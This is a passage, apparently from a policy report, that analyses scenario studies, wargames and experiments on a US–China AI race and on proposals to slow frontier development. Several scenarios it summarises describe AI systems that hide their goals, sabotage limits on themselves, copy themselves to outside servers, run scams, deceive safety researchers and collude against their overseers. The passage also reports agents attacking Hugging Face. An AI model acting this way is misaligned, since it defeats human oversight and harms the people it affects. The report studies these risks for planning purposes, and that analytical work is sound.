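More than 70 experts contributed. The procedure makes people consider futures they would not otherwise have thought of, but it also loses information. The geopolitical uncertainty combined cooperation on AI with the general level of conflict and the state of supply chains, so a world with both a strong AI agreement and a major war fit neither extreme. None of the five uncertainties directly measured one country's lead over another, although game-theoretic models suggest that the lead strongly affects how much risk each side takes. Because the experts voted for variety, their choice does not show which futures they thought likely.

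### The update of June 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps most of this framework but separates job losses from the level of use, which makes six uncertainties. It scores each one from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two extremes. This is more realistic, but it allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, too many to discuss one by one. The table gives three of the six scores.

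| Scenario | Capability | Security | Cooperation | Competition in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 3 | The US lead is narrow. Companies compete on price, which suits China's factories and power supply. |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 2 | Many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and the world splits into American and Chinese spheres. |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 5 | Rivalry continues, but dangerous incidents have led allies to agree on safety standards. |
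| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 1 | Two US companies hold nearly the whole market, and other countries depend on them. |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 1 | The United States and China are in an arms race. |

States continue to compete in all five scenarios. Even the top cooperation score, 5, describes a world where countries compete and build military AI but share some rules. In Augmented Growth, those rules apply to allies such as the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Compliance is only partial, and the scenario does not require China to sign anything. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that the race between Washington and Beijing has ended.

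The lowest score covers two very different situations. In Take-Off the great powers may be close to war, while in Transformation Economy the main problem for Britain is dependence on American suppliers. A forecast that used only the scores would lose that difference.

The office expects more capable AI to strengthen arms-race dynamics, but says powerful systems could also frighten countries into cooperating. The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have the same capability score and opposite cooperation scores. They also differ in market concentration, adoption and job losses, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of cooperation.

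### What the race does in "Take-Off"

In this scenario, the leading AI systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive work from 2029. The top American companies have joined a public-private partnership that controls the most advanced systems. China is close behind and has nationalised its AI sector. Even a small lead could leave an adversary defenceless against cyberattacks, so states act recklessly to avoid falling behind for good. The Americans give their best system control of critical infrastructure and dismiss warnings about it. The system has hidden goals and sabotages work that might limit its freedom.

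Rivalry causes only part of this disaster. The Government Office for Science attributes the sudden progress mainly to AI that automates AI research, and the hidden goals to accidents in training. Both could happen in a country with no rival. People ignore the warnings and hand over so much control so soon because of the rivalry.

An analyst can check this by raising the cooperation score from 1 to 3 and rereading the story. The dangerous system still exists, but its developers now have more reason to stop and investigate the leaked memo, which suggests the system tried to copy itself to an outside server.

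The most similar scenario in the 2023 set had a cooperation score of 2, which the office lowered to 1 for Take-Off because the AI race was a key theme. Take-Off therefore describes what might follow if rapid progress and a race occurred together, and is not evidence that rapid progress causes a race.

### A small example with eight combinations

Three uncertainties are enough to show how the method works. Suppose an analyst wants scenarios for 2030 and defines them as follows:

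- **Pace:** progress is fast if AI at least triples the speed of AI research, and slow otherwise.
- **Lead:** the lead is narrow if the leading country is less than a year ahead, and wide otherwise.
- **Cooperation:** the United States and China either have a binding agreement that limits the most powerful models or have none.

The thresholds for pace and lead come from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. A first attempt at the eight combinations might look like this:

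| Pace | Lead | Agreement | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Narrow | No | Keep. Each side fears that the other will overtake it. |
| Fast | Narrow | Yes | Keep. A serious accident could persuade both to accept limits. |
| Fast | Wide | No | Keep. The leader can set its own pace. |
| Fast | Wide | Yes | Strike out. The follower would be agreeing to stay behind. |
| Slow | Narrow | No | Keep. This is ordinary commercial and military rivalry. |
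| Slow | Narrow | Yes | Strike out. AI is not dangerous enough to justify costly limits. |
| Slow | Wide | No | Strike out. The follower has had time to catch up. |
| Slow | Wide | Yes | Strike out, for both of the last two reasons. |

Four combinations remain, but a critic could restore at least two of the others, because a slow pace and a wide lead can go together. Under the Institute for Progress's rule for converting compute into months, the American lead from compute alone would grow from 13 months to 24 if slower progress meant that the leader's effective compute doubled every six months instead of every 3.25. Even if distillation recovered half of that, the leader would be a year ahead. This counts against the claim that slow progress lets a follower catch up. The British office makes a similar assumption about open-weight models, though it adds that the gap might not close.

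The objection to combining a wide lead with an agreement is also too strong. A leader could offer the follower trade, chips or access to its models in return for limits. Such a deal might be unlikely, but it is possible, and the analyst should exclude only combinations that cannot happen. If the analyst publishes the reasons for each exclusion, other people can restore any combination that was excluded by mistake.

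Six combinations remain after these corrections, but they are not necessarily equally likely. An analyst could accept the table and still think the first row more likely than all the others combined.

### Rivalry as one pathway among several

The Centre for Future Generations used the same method on a larger scale between August 2024 and April 2025. It began with 25 factors and kept the nine that mattered most for decisions and depended least on one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. Four of the nine concern competition directly: whether the US lead over China is under a year, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, whether both governments have launched huge projects to outpace each other, and whether a binding international agreement restricts the most powerful models.

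The researchers narrowed down the 512 combinations by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together, rather than judging each combination separately. Each pair they rejected eliminated 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. One rejected pair was an arms race and AI that does not greatly speed up AI research. The Centre for Future Generations argued that AI would probably not become a top security priority without the rapid gains that automated research brings.

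That rule is doubtful, because governments can race because of what they expect, as the United States did over the missile gap. In the Centre's own "Arms Race" story, both governments start their projects in 2026, more than a year before AI agents dramatically accelerate the American one. The story fits the rule only because both conditions are true by the end. Applying the rule removed every future in which two governments race for years without reaching a breakthrough.

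The Centre removed other scenarios because they were less useful to policymakers. It left out the case in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale harm, and stated that this was not because the case was unlikely. The remaining scenarios were therefore selected as problems worth preparing for. They suit planners, but would mislead anyone who treated them as a representative sample of what may happen.

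Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, turned the results into five scenarios with two endings each. The part that rivalry plays varies widely:

- In "The Plateau", progress stalls in 2026. The trade war goes on, but talk of an AI arms race fades because defence analysts no longer expect AI to bring a decisive military advantage.
- In "Big AI", the fiercest contest is between American companies. China lacks chips, and it stops short of an arms race because AI agents are economically valuable but not militarily decisive.
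- In "Diplomacy", a system called Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000 through scams. The shock leads Washington and Beijing to restrict public releases, although neither will stop its own internal research.
- In "Arms Race", both governments believe that AI will decide who holds military power, and neither can verify what the other is doing.
- In "Take-off", governments back national champions, and companies postpone safety work because any delay that might give a rival six months is unacceptable.

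The United States and China distrust each other in all five stories, but an all-out race develops only when leaders also believe that AI will be decisive. This suggests that a race requires both conditions, but the belief is an assumption in the stories, so they illustrate the claim without testing it. Forecasters can still watch whether officials on each side describe AI as one military technology among many or as the one that will settle the contest.

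In "Arms Race", the president starts a secret project after an American company shows officials a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. China discovers the project, pools its companies' computing power and, in 2027, steals the American models. The United States tightens its export controls and, in February 2028, disables much of the power supply to China's main AI site, setting China back a month. That July, China demands a pause in military AI. The United States refuses because it could not verify compliance. One ending is a war over Taiwan, and the other is a nuclear standoff followed by a fragile truce. Özcan and colleagues make the refusal understandable, because doubt that China would keep its promise is enough for the Americans to refuse even if they do not want a war.

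### "AI 2027" as a single chain of decisions

The AI Futures Project used a very different design for *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote one story with dates, and asked at each stage what would plausibly happen next. Its main characters are OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. Rivalry influences almost every important decision:

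1. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, because it wants to beat both DeepCent and its American competitors.
2. In mid-2026 China's leaders conclude that they are falling behind. They bring the country's researchers and chips together under DeepCent, and their spies prepare to steal OpenBrain's models.
3. In early 2027 China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest system. The White House tightens security at the company and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent.
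4. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to build Agent-3, which outperforms the best human programmers. When trailing American companies release competing products, OpenBrain answers with a cheaper version for the public.
5. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person. Safety researchers find signs that it is deceiving them, but DeepCent is only about two months behind.
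6. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 or slow down.

The story then splits. If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. Officials give that successor more and more power, partly to stay ahead of China. The American and Chinese systems later arrange a false peace between their countries, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone.

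If the committee slows down, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. The government moves other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain to protect its lead. People keep control of superintelligence, but only a very small group of them, and the United States eventually makes a deal with China. Fear of China also shapes the slowdown, since it limits how long OpenBrain can wait and justifies concentrating so much power in one place.

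The committee's choice depends heavily on OpenBrain's two-month lead. If OpenBrain halted completely for three months and DeepCent kept its pace, DeepCent would end up a month ahead. If OpenBrain instead had a lead of six to seven months, the gap Epoch AI measured in late 2026, it would still be three to four months ahead after the same halt. But in the story, AI has sped up research so much that a few months cover what would once have taken years, so even a short halt would lose a great deal of progress.

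The main advantage of a causal chain like this is that it is easy to criticise in detail. Someone who thinks OpenBrain would have stopped the theft can work out that DeepCent would then be further behind and the committee would have less reason to fear a pause. The dates also let people compare the story with what actually happens. A set of broad scenarios is harder to prove wrong, because some part of it will fit almost any future.

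A scenario that follows a single line of events leaves out most of what could happen. Two endings do not make up for this weakness, because both start from the same theft, dominant company and dangerous system.

### What four rivals change

The AI Futures Project later wrote a scenario with four rivals instead of one dominant company and its pursuer. This fits the American market better, since the leading company there changes often. It also makes the fork in *AI 2027* much less decisive, because one company's committee can no longer slow all frontier AI development.

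Suppose that when one company pauses, each of the others has a 20 percent chance of continuing to race. The chance that at least one continues rises from 20 percent with one other company to about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³) with three, if they decide independently. In practice each company would watch the others, so one that kept racing could lead the rest to do the same. That strengthens the case for a rule that binds them all, which Gan's model also supports.

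More rivals could also make the outcome safer. If one company's system behaves suspiciously, officials can turn to another, so they have less reason to overlook the problem. Researchers could use one company's AI to examine another's. The scenario writer has to decide what several powerful systems with different goals would do. They might expose each other, fight for influence or cooperate against the people who run them, and each leads to a very different ending.

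### The race from outside

Most governments will not build frontier models, so the terms on which the winner shares its technology matter more to them than who wins. In the British version of Take-Off, the United States gives its Five Eyes allies limited access to the best systems several months late, and the public waits several months more. Countries such as Britain lose much of their influence. In Transformation Economy, access to the most advanced systems sometimes depends on a country's geopolitical alignment.

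European governments fare differently in each of Özcan and colleagues' scenarios. In "Arms Race", European models are about nine months behind. Without warning the EU, the United States stops European manufacturers from selling chipmaking equipment to China. When the European Commission's president condemns the race, the United States threatens to withdraw American AI products from Europe, and European leaders soften their statements because Europe depends too heavily on American technology to resist.

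The threat can also come from companies. In one ending of "Big AI", Europe is 12 to 18 months behind and three American companies dominate the market. The companies warn that new data rules could force them to leave, and the EU weakens the rules.

Outsiders gain influence when the leading powers need them or when there are many suppliers. In the truce that ends one version of "Arms Race", European and neutral auditors inspect data centres because neither superpower trusts the other. The EU then argues successfully that it needs its own advanced AI to understand what it is monitoring. In the British office's Open Frontier, competition between American, European and Chinese suppliers keeps prices low and makes other countries less dependent on the United States. But China sets the technical standards in most regions, and criminals and hostile states often use the same cheap models. A middle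 power may therefore prefer several close competitors for economic reasons but fewer for security reasons.

### How scenarios mislead forecasters

Readers easily mistake a vivid scenario for a likely one. Neither the British office nor the Centre for Future Generations gives probabilities for its scenarios. The office stresses that the real future will combine elements of several of its five scenarios, so it would be a mistake to divide 100 percent probability among them.

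A forecaster can instead take one claim out of a story and define it precisely. The Centre has already done much of this for escalation: it counts the rivalry as escalating when both governments have launched major projects, such as investments of more than $10 billion or the nationalisation of companies, to outpace each other towards a decisive strategic advantage. "Will this happen by the end of 2028?" is close to a usable question, though someone would still have to decide how to tell whether the governments' purpose was to outpace each other in this way.

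*AI 2027* and "Arms Race" both include stolen American models and a united Chinese effort. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scenarios had been developed independently, because the Centre exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team and drew on an earlier story by Kokotajlo when choosing its factors.

The British Government Office for Science deliberately leaves new policies by its own government out of its scenarios, so that a civil servant testing a proposed law can see how the world might look without it. This makes the scenarios bleaker than a forecast should be. The office wrote in its first report that it was implausible to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030. The scenarios are best read as conditional on British inaction, though the office does not apply that condition strictly. Augmented Growth includes safety standards shared by the Five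 Eyes, which Britain could hardly join without making a policy decision.

Other governments act freely in the British scenarios, as the American partnership and Chinese nationalisation in Take-Off show. Özcan and colleagues and *AI 2027* also include government responses, which makes their stories more realistic but harder to use for testing a policy. If a treaty fails in the story because the author thinks treaties fail, the reader learns only the author's opinion of treaties. As a partial remedy, the British office suggests introducing a shock and seeing whether a plan survives it. In one of its examples, the big technology companies can't catch up when one of them gets ahead, although analysts expect them to.

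## Testing the scenarios in games and experiments

In a written scenario, one author or team decides what every side does, whereas in a game different people play each side and try to make their opponents' plans fail. Players also do things the designer didn't ask for. In one long-running game about AI, the players representing China's government and those representing a Chinese technology company often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, although the organisers had introduced them as separate teams.

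### How "Intelligence Rising" works

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise that researchers linked to Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, an average of four to five hours each.

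In the basic version, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. They compete to develop "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A turn covers two years:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research capacity among the available technologies. It can keep these choices secret.
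3. Once every team has committed itself, the facilitator works out the results, using dice and each team's budget and scores for soft, military and cyber power.

Research unlocks more advanced AI, but it also creates problems such as disinformation and unemployment. If nobody deals with these problems, a global stability score falls, often from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

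The evidence comes from the memories of the three people who ran the games. A fourth author, who had run none of them, gave each facilitator their own notes, asked them to list their observations separately, and then led them in grouping the answers. The facilitators had filled in written forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The findings therefore mostly use words such as "often" and "a few", with hardly any counts.

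### Three kinds of race

Companies almost always raced each other when all research was public. They poached each other's researchers and put off safety work, while telling both governments how important safety was. When a team was ready to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator nearly always offered it the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that a real company can wait, though OpenAI was giving up one product release rather than the final prize the players were competing for.

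In most games, the governments also raced by funding companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. American companies usually sided with their government, but they wanted favourable rules in return and deceived it more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs.

In a large minority of games, the two states raced directly, which often required a government to take over a company or form a close partnership with one. Takeovers were easier in China, partly because the facilitators made American teams that tried to nationalise a company pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or the courts.

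In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. Without a treaty protecting its independence, the losing side could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence, as Katzke and Futerman also argue. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events across all the games. Late in a game, one side often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a successful theft on the last turn could wipe out a lead that had taken hours to build.

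### When players cooperated

Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not give an exact number. Cooperation usually followed government intervention, through nationalisation or a partnership. A good outcome was most likely when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and then signed a treaty with strict verification. Races often led to last-minute negotiations, but these usually failed.

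After an agreement was signed, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more work into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. American elections could undo an agreement, especially when a Republican president replaced a Democrat. In some games, governments acted firmly on safety in the early turns and then lost interest.

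Pausing development before anyone had AGI frequently led to better outcomes, although the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic. Since no team delayed deployment once it had AGI, restraint may be easier to agree on early. Abraham and colleagues' model gives a similar result, because in it the temptation to cheat grows as AGI gets closer.

The facilitators also changed their minds. They came to believe that a good agreement must guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, whoever wins. With such a guarantee, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory as far better than a catastrophe.

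### Who ran the games and who played them

The facilitators designed the game, ran it and co-wrote the study. One purpose of the game is to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, and the facilitators built some of its lessons into the rules. For example, under these rules companies outpace governments unless the governments act early, so the finding that governments react too late partly results from the design. The facilitators also regularly compared notes, so their three accounts are not independent.

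The players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. At least 39 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Their knowledge made the moves more realistic, but many of them must also have known what the game was meant to teach. Players could be more reckless than real leaders because they lose nothing if an attack they order on a data centre starts a war. Their concern about AI risk could also make them more careful, so it is hard to say which way the results are biased.

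The findings about China are especially weak. Players tended to portray its government as steady and careful about safety, but most players were Westerners who felt less comfortable in Chinese roles. The game also treated start-ups as outside shocks, so OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek did not have their own teams.

A session's time limit may affect the results too. If players can tell that a game is nearly over, they have less reason to protect their reputation and more reason to gamble than real governments, which would have to live with the consequences and deal with each other again. Several teams often reached radically transformative AI together on the final turn.

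### A Canadian workshop without moves

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed scenarios in small groups, but nobody took turns or played against an opponent.

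The organisers combined five levels of AI capability, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gave 30 combinations. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe the five scenarios they chose:

| Scenario for 2030 | Who controls the most advanced AI | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Many companies and countries | Encourage adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
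| Precarious Precipice | Many, but AGI could be one breakthrough away | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states with superintelligence | Cooperate to reduce the risk of war |
| Hyperpower | One company or state with superintelligence | Cooperate so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue superintelligence | Nobody | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

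They favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They consider it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030, but included two scenarios in which people do, since some companies and policymakers are aiming for that.

The group that discussed American control of a single superintelligence identified nuclear war as the main risk, because an adversary might strike before the gap became too wide, even if it misjudged the system's capabilities. This resembles the attacks by losing teams in Intelligence Rising. But the Canadian participants were reasoning about what might happen, so the similarity adds only a little support.

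The group that considered Chinese control found no benefits, and some participants called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The Intelligence Rising facilitators, who had spent years watching teams bargain with a simulated China, had moved towards the opposite view. Neither group had evidence of how Beijing would use such a system.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments prepare now for AGI or superintelligence within five years. They list "no regrets" policies that would help in most futures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and limits on AI in military decisions. Other policies, such as emergency plans for a rogue system, are "necessary bets" needed mainly in one scenario. They would begin both kinds immediately, because a sudden advance might leave no time to prepare. Their most ambitious proposal is that nobody should build AGI or superintelligence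 until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. Countries outside the race could start work on agreements that the United States and China might join later.

The report deliberately ignores political feasibility in its list, and some of the items conflict. For instance, spreading control of AI more widely would reduce the risk of tyranny but make it harder to limit dangerous systems. The report also suggests protocols for predictable sabotage and retaliation, to prevent sudden escalation. Nobody at the workshop played the country whose project was being sabotaged, so the exercise could not test whether that country would hold back as intended.

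### People and language models in a simpler race

Laboratory experiments reduce the race to one repeated choice. *Humans Are More Diverse*, an August 2026 study co-written by the researchers Domingos and Han, among others, has language models play a race that the two had earlier tested on people.

In each round, two companies independently choose safe or unsafe development, then see each other's choice. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. An unsafe choice also earns more in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

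The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round, there is a 20 percent chance that it ends, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Because players don't know which round will be the last, they cannot save an unsafe move for it. The company that is further ahead at the end wins 100, and tied companies split the prize.

The winner then faces a private risk of losing everything it has earned, including the prize. This risk equals the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser always keeps its earnings from the rounds. The table shows a company's expected total in a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe.

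| Company's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe round | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

One unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize, so a player is strongly tempted to cheat a little even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. But the rival sees the move afterwards and can catch up by copying it.

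Domingos and Han compared people's behaviour with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. As reconstructed in the later study, the model predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98 percent to 2 percent when the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent. People's choices did not clearly differ between those two conditions. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so or if they were behind. Their willingness to take risks in a separate test before the race predicted almost nothing about their choices. These results give forecasters reason to doubt that real players will follow an equilibrium.

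People made unsafe choices 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. The seven language models in the main comparison ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54 percent, but the rival's last move, which was by far the best predictor of what people did next, was a poor predictor of the model's choices. When the researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns, people used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 sequence fell into two.

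GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often with four players (27 percent of the time) than with three (16 percent) or five (22 percent). The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of adding a rival.

The instructions given to a model can matter more than the race. Telling models to act as a very risk-seeking executive instead of a very cautious one raised their rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An analyst could therefore get almost any result by rewording the prompt.

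It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The study tested this on a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The models in the main comparison may have understood the game better, but the study reports no similar test for them.

Even a perfect player would reveal little about catastrophic risk in this game, because a failure hurts only the company that took the risk.

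### From a game to a forecast

Games are most useful for finding paths that a forecaster has overlooked. A forecaster who measures only the lead in AI might miss a country that is behind in AI but has better hackers. A forecaster might also assume that a signed treaty will last, and forget that the next American election could undo it.

A game can also test whether a plan works. An analyst who proposes that the United States and China inspect each other's data centres could run ten games with inspections and ten without, and tell one team in each to cheat if it can. If secret projects succeed in eight games without inspections and three with them, the inspections probably help under the rules of that game. The three games in which cheating succeeded despite inspections may be even more useful, because the analyst can see how the teams evaded the inspectors and repair the plan.

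The three successes in ten do not mean that China or the United States would have a 30 percent chance of cheating successfully, because the players, rules and facilitator all affect that number. Running a thousand more games would give a more precise estimate of the success rate in the game but would not make the game more realistic.

The samples are also small. No team in 43 games of Intelligence Rising delayed deployment for safety. But even if one team in every game had faced that choice, with a 5 percent chance of waiting, the chance of seeing no delay would be 0.95⁴³, or about 11 percent. So the results would not rule out occasional restraint even if the games were a fair sample of real races.

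A forecaster who learns from these games that the losing side might attack should look for evidence of that in what real governments say and do.

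## Testing the forecast against a deliberate slowdown

A forecaster who bases a forecast on a race assumes that the rivals will keep pushing each other forward. Leaving out a slowdown in effect gives it a probability of zero. Yet in 2026 the heads of several leading American companies called for a slower pace, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after their models broke into outside systems.

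A slowdown could take at least four forms. The table shows how each would change a forecast that a US company will have built and released a model of a certain strength by June 2028.

| Version | What companies would do | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on compute or automated AI research | Build more slowly | The model arrives later |
| Longer holds before release | Build at the same speed but release later | The model exists in June, but the public has to wait |
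| Capability thresholds | Stop at a set level until their safeguards are good enough | No change below that level, and a delay of unknown length above it |
| Full moratorium | Stop training stronger models | The model does not arrive until the moratorium ends |

### What the companies and their staff have proposed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities could grow faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow all frontier AI development. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop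 those tools.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress report that the letter later had more than 1,300 signatures. They identify three claims behind it: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. They want the government to prepare for pacing with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. A forecaster can therefore expect some preparation even if no slowdown follows.

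In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on 12 September for AI development to slow down immediately. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He argued that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

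Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

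Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The plan also has a competitive side, as Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that, under the proposal, companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, and that public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release.

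Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which contains two principles. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, though that limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would set a series of capability thresholds that companies may cross only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

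Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree mainly about who should decide. Amodei wants a law, whereas Altman and Brockman want standards shared by the companies. Neither company supports a full moratorium. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The newsletter thezvi points out that only the first reason depends on China, and argues that Amodei should say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every country.

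### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company will use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision and the delay would continue if safety work was not far enough along by January.

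Six weeks is about a fifth of a six-and-a-half-month lead over China, but perhaps half of a three-month lead over another American company. The delay therefore exposes Anthropic more to competition from OpenAI and Google than from DeepSeek. Anthropic should lose less than six weeks, because it can keep improving its existing models while it waits. But each lost week now means more lost progress than it used to. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of that work now equals about twelve weeks at the old speed.

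The delay shows that a leading company may slow one part of its work without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which a simple prisoner's dilemma would not predict. It is too short to show that companies will accept large losses for safety. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, but this is weak evidence that investors approved of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the stock on the same day.

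### Whether China would overtake

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would continue at the same speed and take the lead. ChinaTalk tested this objection for limits on inputs and longer delays before release, and concluded that both are more compatible with an American lead than many people think. The United States could therefore regulate its companies without first reaching an agreement with China.

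Each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than the share suggests. If US companies gave up half their compute, their compute advantage over Chinese companies would fall from 16:1 to 8:1. By the Institute for Progress's rule, they would lose about 3.3 months of lead. The observed lead of 6.5 months would shrink to between 3.25 and 4.9 months, depending on how much Chinese companies still gained from distillation.

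These figures apply to a single cut, after which compute grows at the same rate in both countries. A fixed cap would reduce the US lead much more. If US companies halved their compute and then stayed at that level while China's doubled every year, a US lead of 8 to 1 after the cut would disappear in three years. Analysts reading a proposal to limit compute should therefore check whether the limit rises over time.

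**Limits on automated research** need a different calculation, because a company that waits to use its newest model can still do research with the previous one. Suppose the old model makes research 1.3 times as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it 1.5 times as fast. During a 90-day wait, the company does 117 days' worth of human research instead of 135. The new model could make up the missing 18 days' worth in 12 days, so the 90-day wait sets the company back by 12 days.

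The wait would lose more time if the new model were much better at research. If it made research four times as fast, the same wait would lose about 61 days. Amodei's speed limit would thus barely slow ordinary progress but would greatly slow the runaway progress he fears. It would also shrink the United States' lead the most when a lead might matter most, unless China's companies were still too far behind to automate their own research.

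Holding back US models for longer deprives Chinese companies of new ones to copy. If distillation and other ways of following save China about six months, and US companies hold back each model for six more months, ChinaTalk expects Chinese companies to lose about six months of new material to copy. The gap in real capability between US and Chinese companies might stay the same or even grow.

The next table shows an example. An American company finishes a model in month 0. It would normally release the model in month 2, and a Chinese company would match it in month 9. In the slowdown, the American company delays the release until month 8.

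| Effect of the longer hold on China | China matches the model | Lead counted from release | Lead counted from completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 9 | 1 month | 9 months |
| Loses 3 months | Month 12 | 4 months | 12 months |
| Loses 6 months | Month 15 | 7 months | 15 months |

The American company's real lead does not shrink in any row, but its public lead shrinks from seven months to four or one in the first two. Indexes that date models by their release would then show China catching up. Politicians might abandon the policy because the measured lead had shrunk.

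Delaying a model's release does not slow the growth of capabilities, so ChinaTalk does not count such holds as pacing. A longer hold would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Holds are more useful against criminals who need public access to a model.

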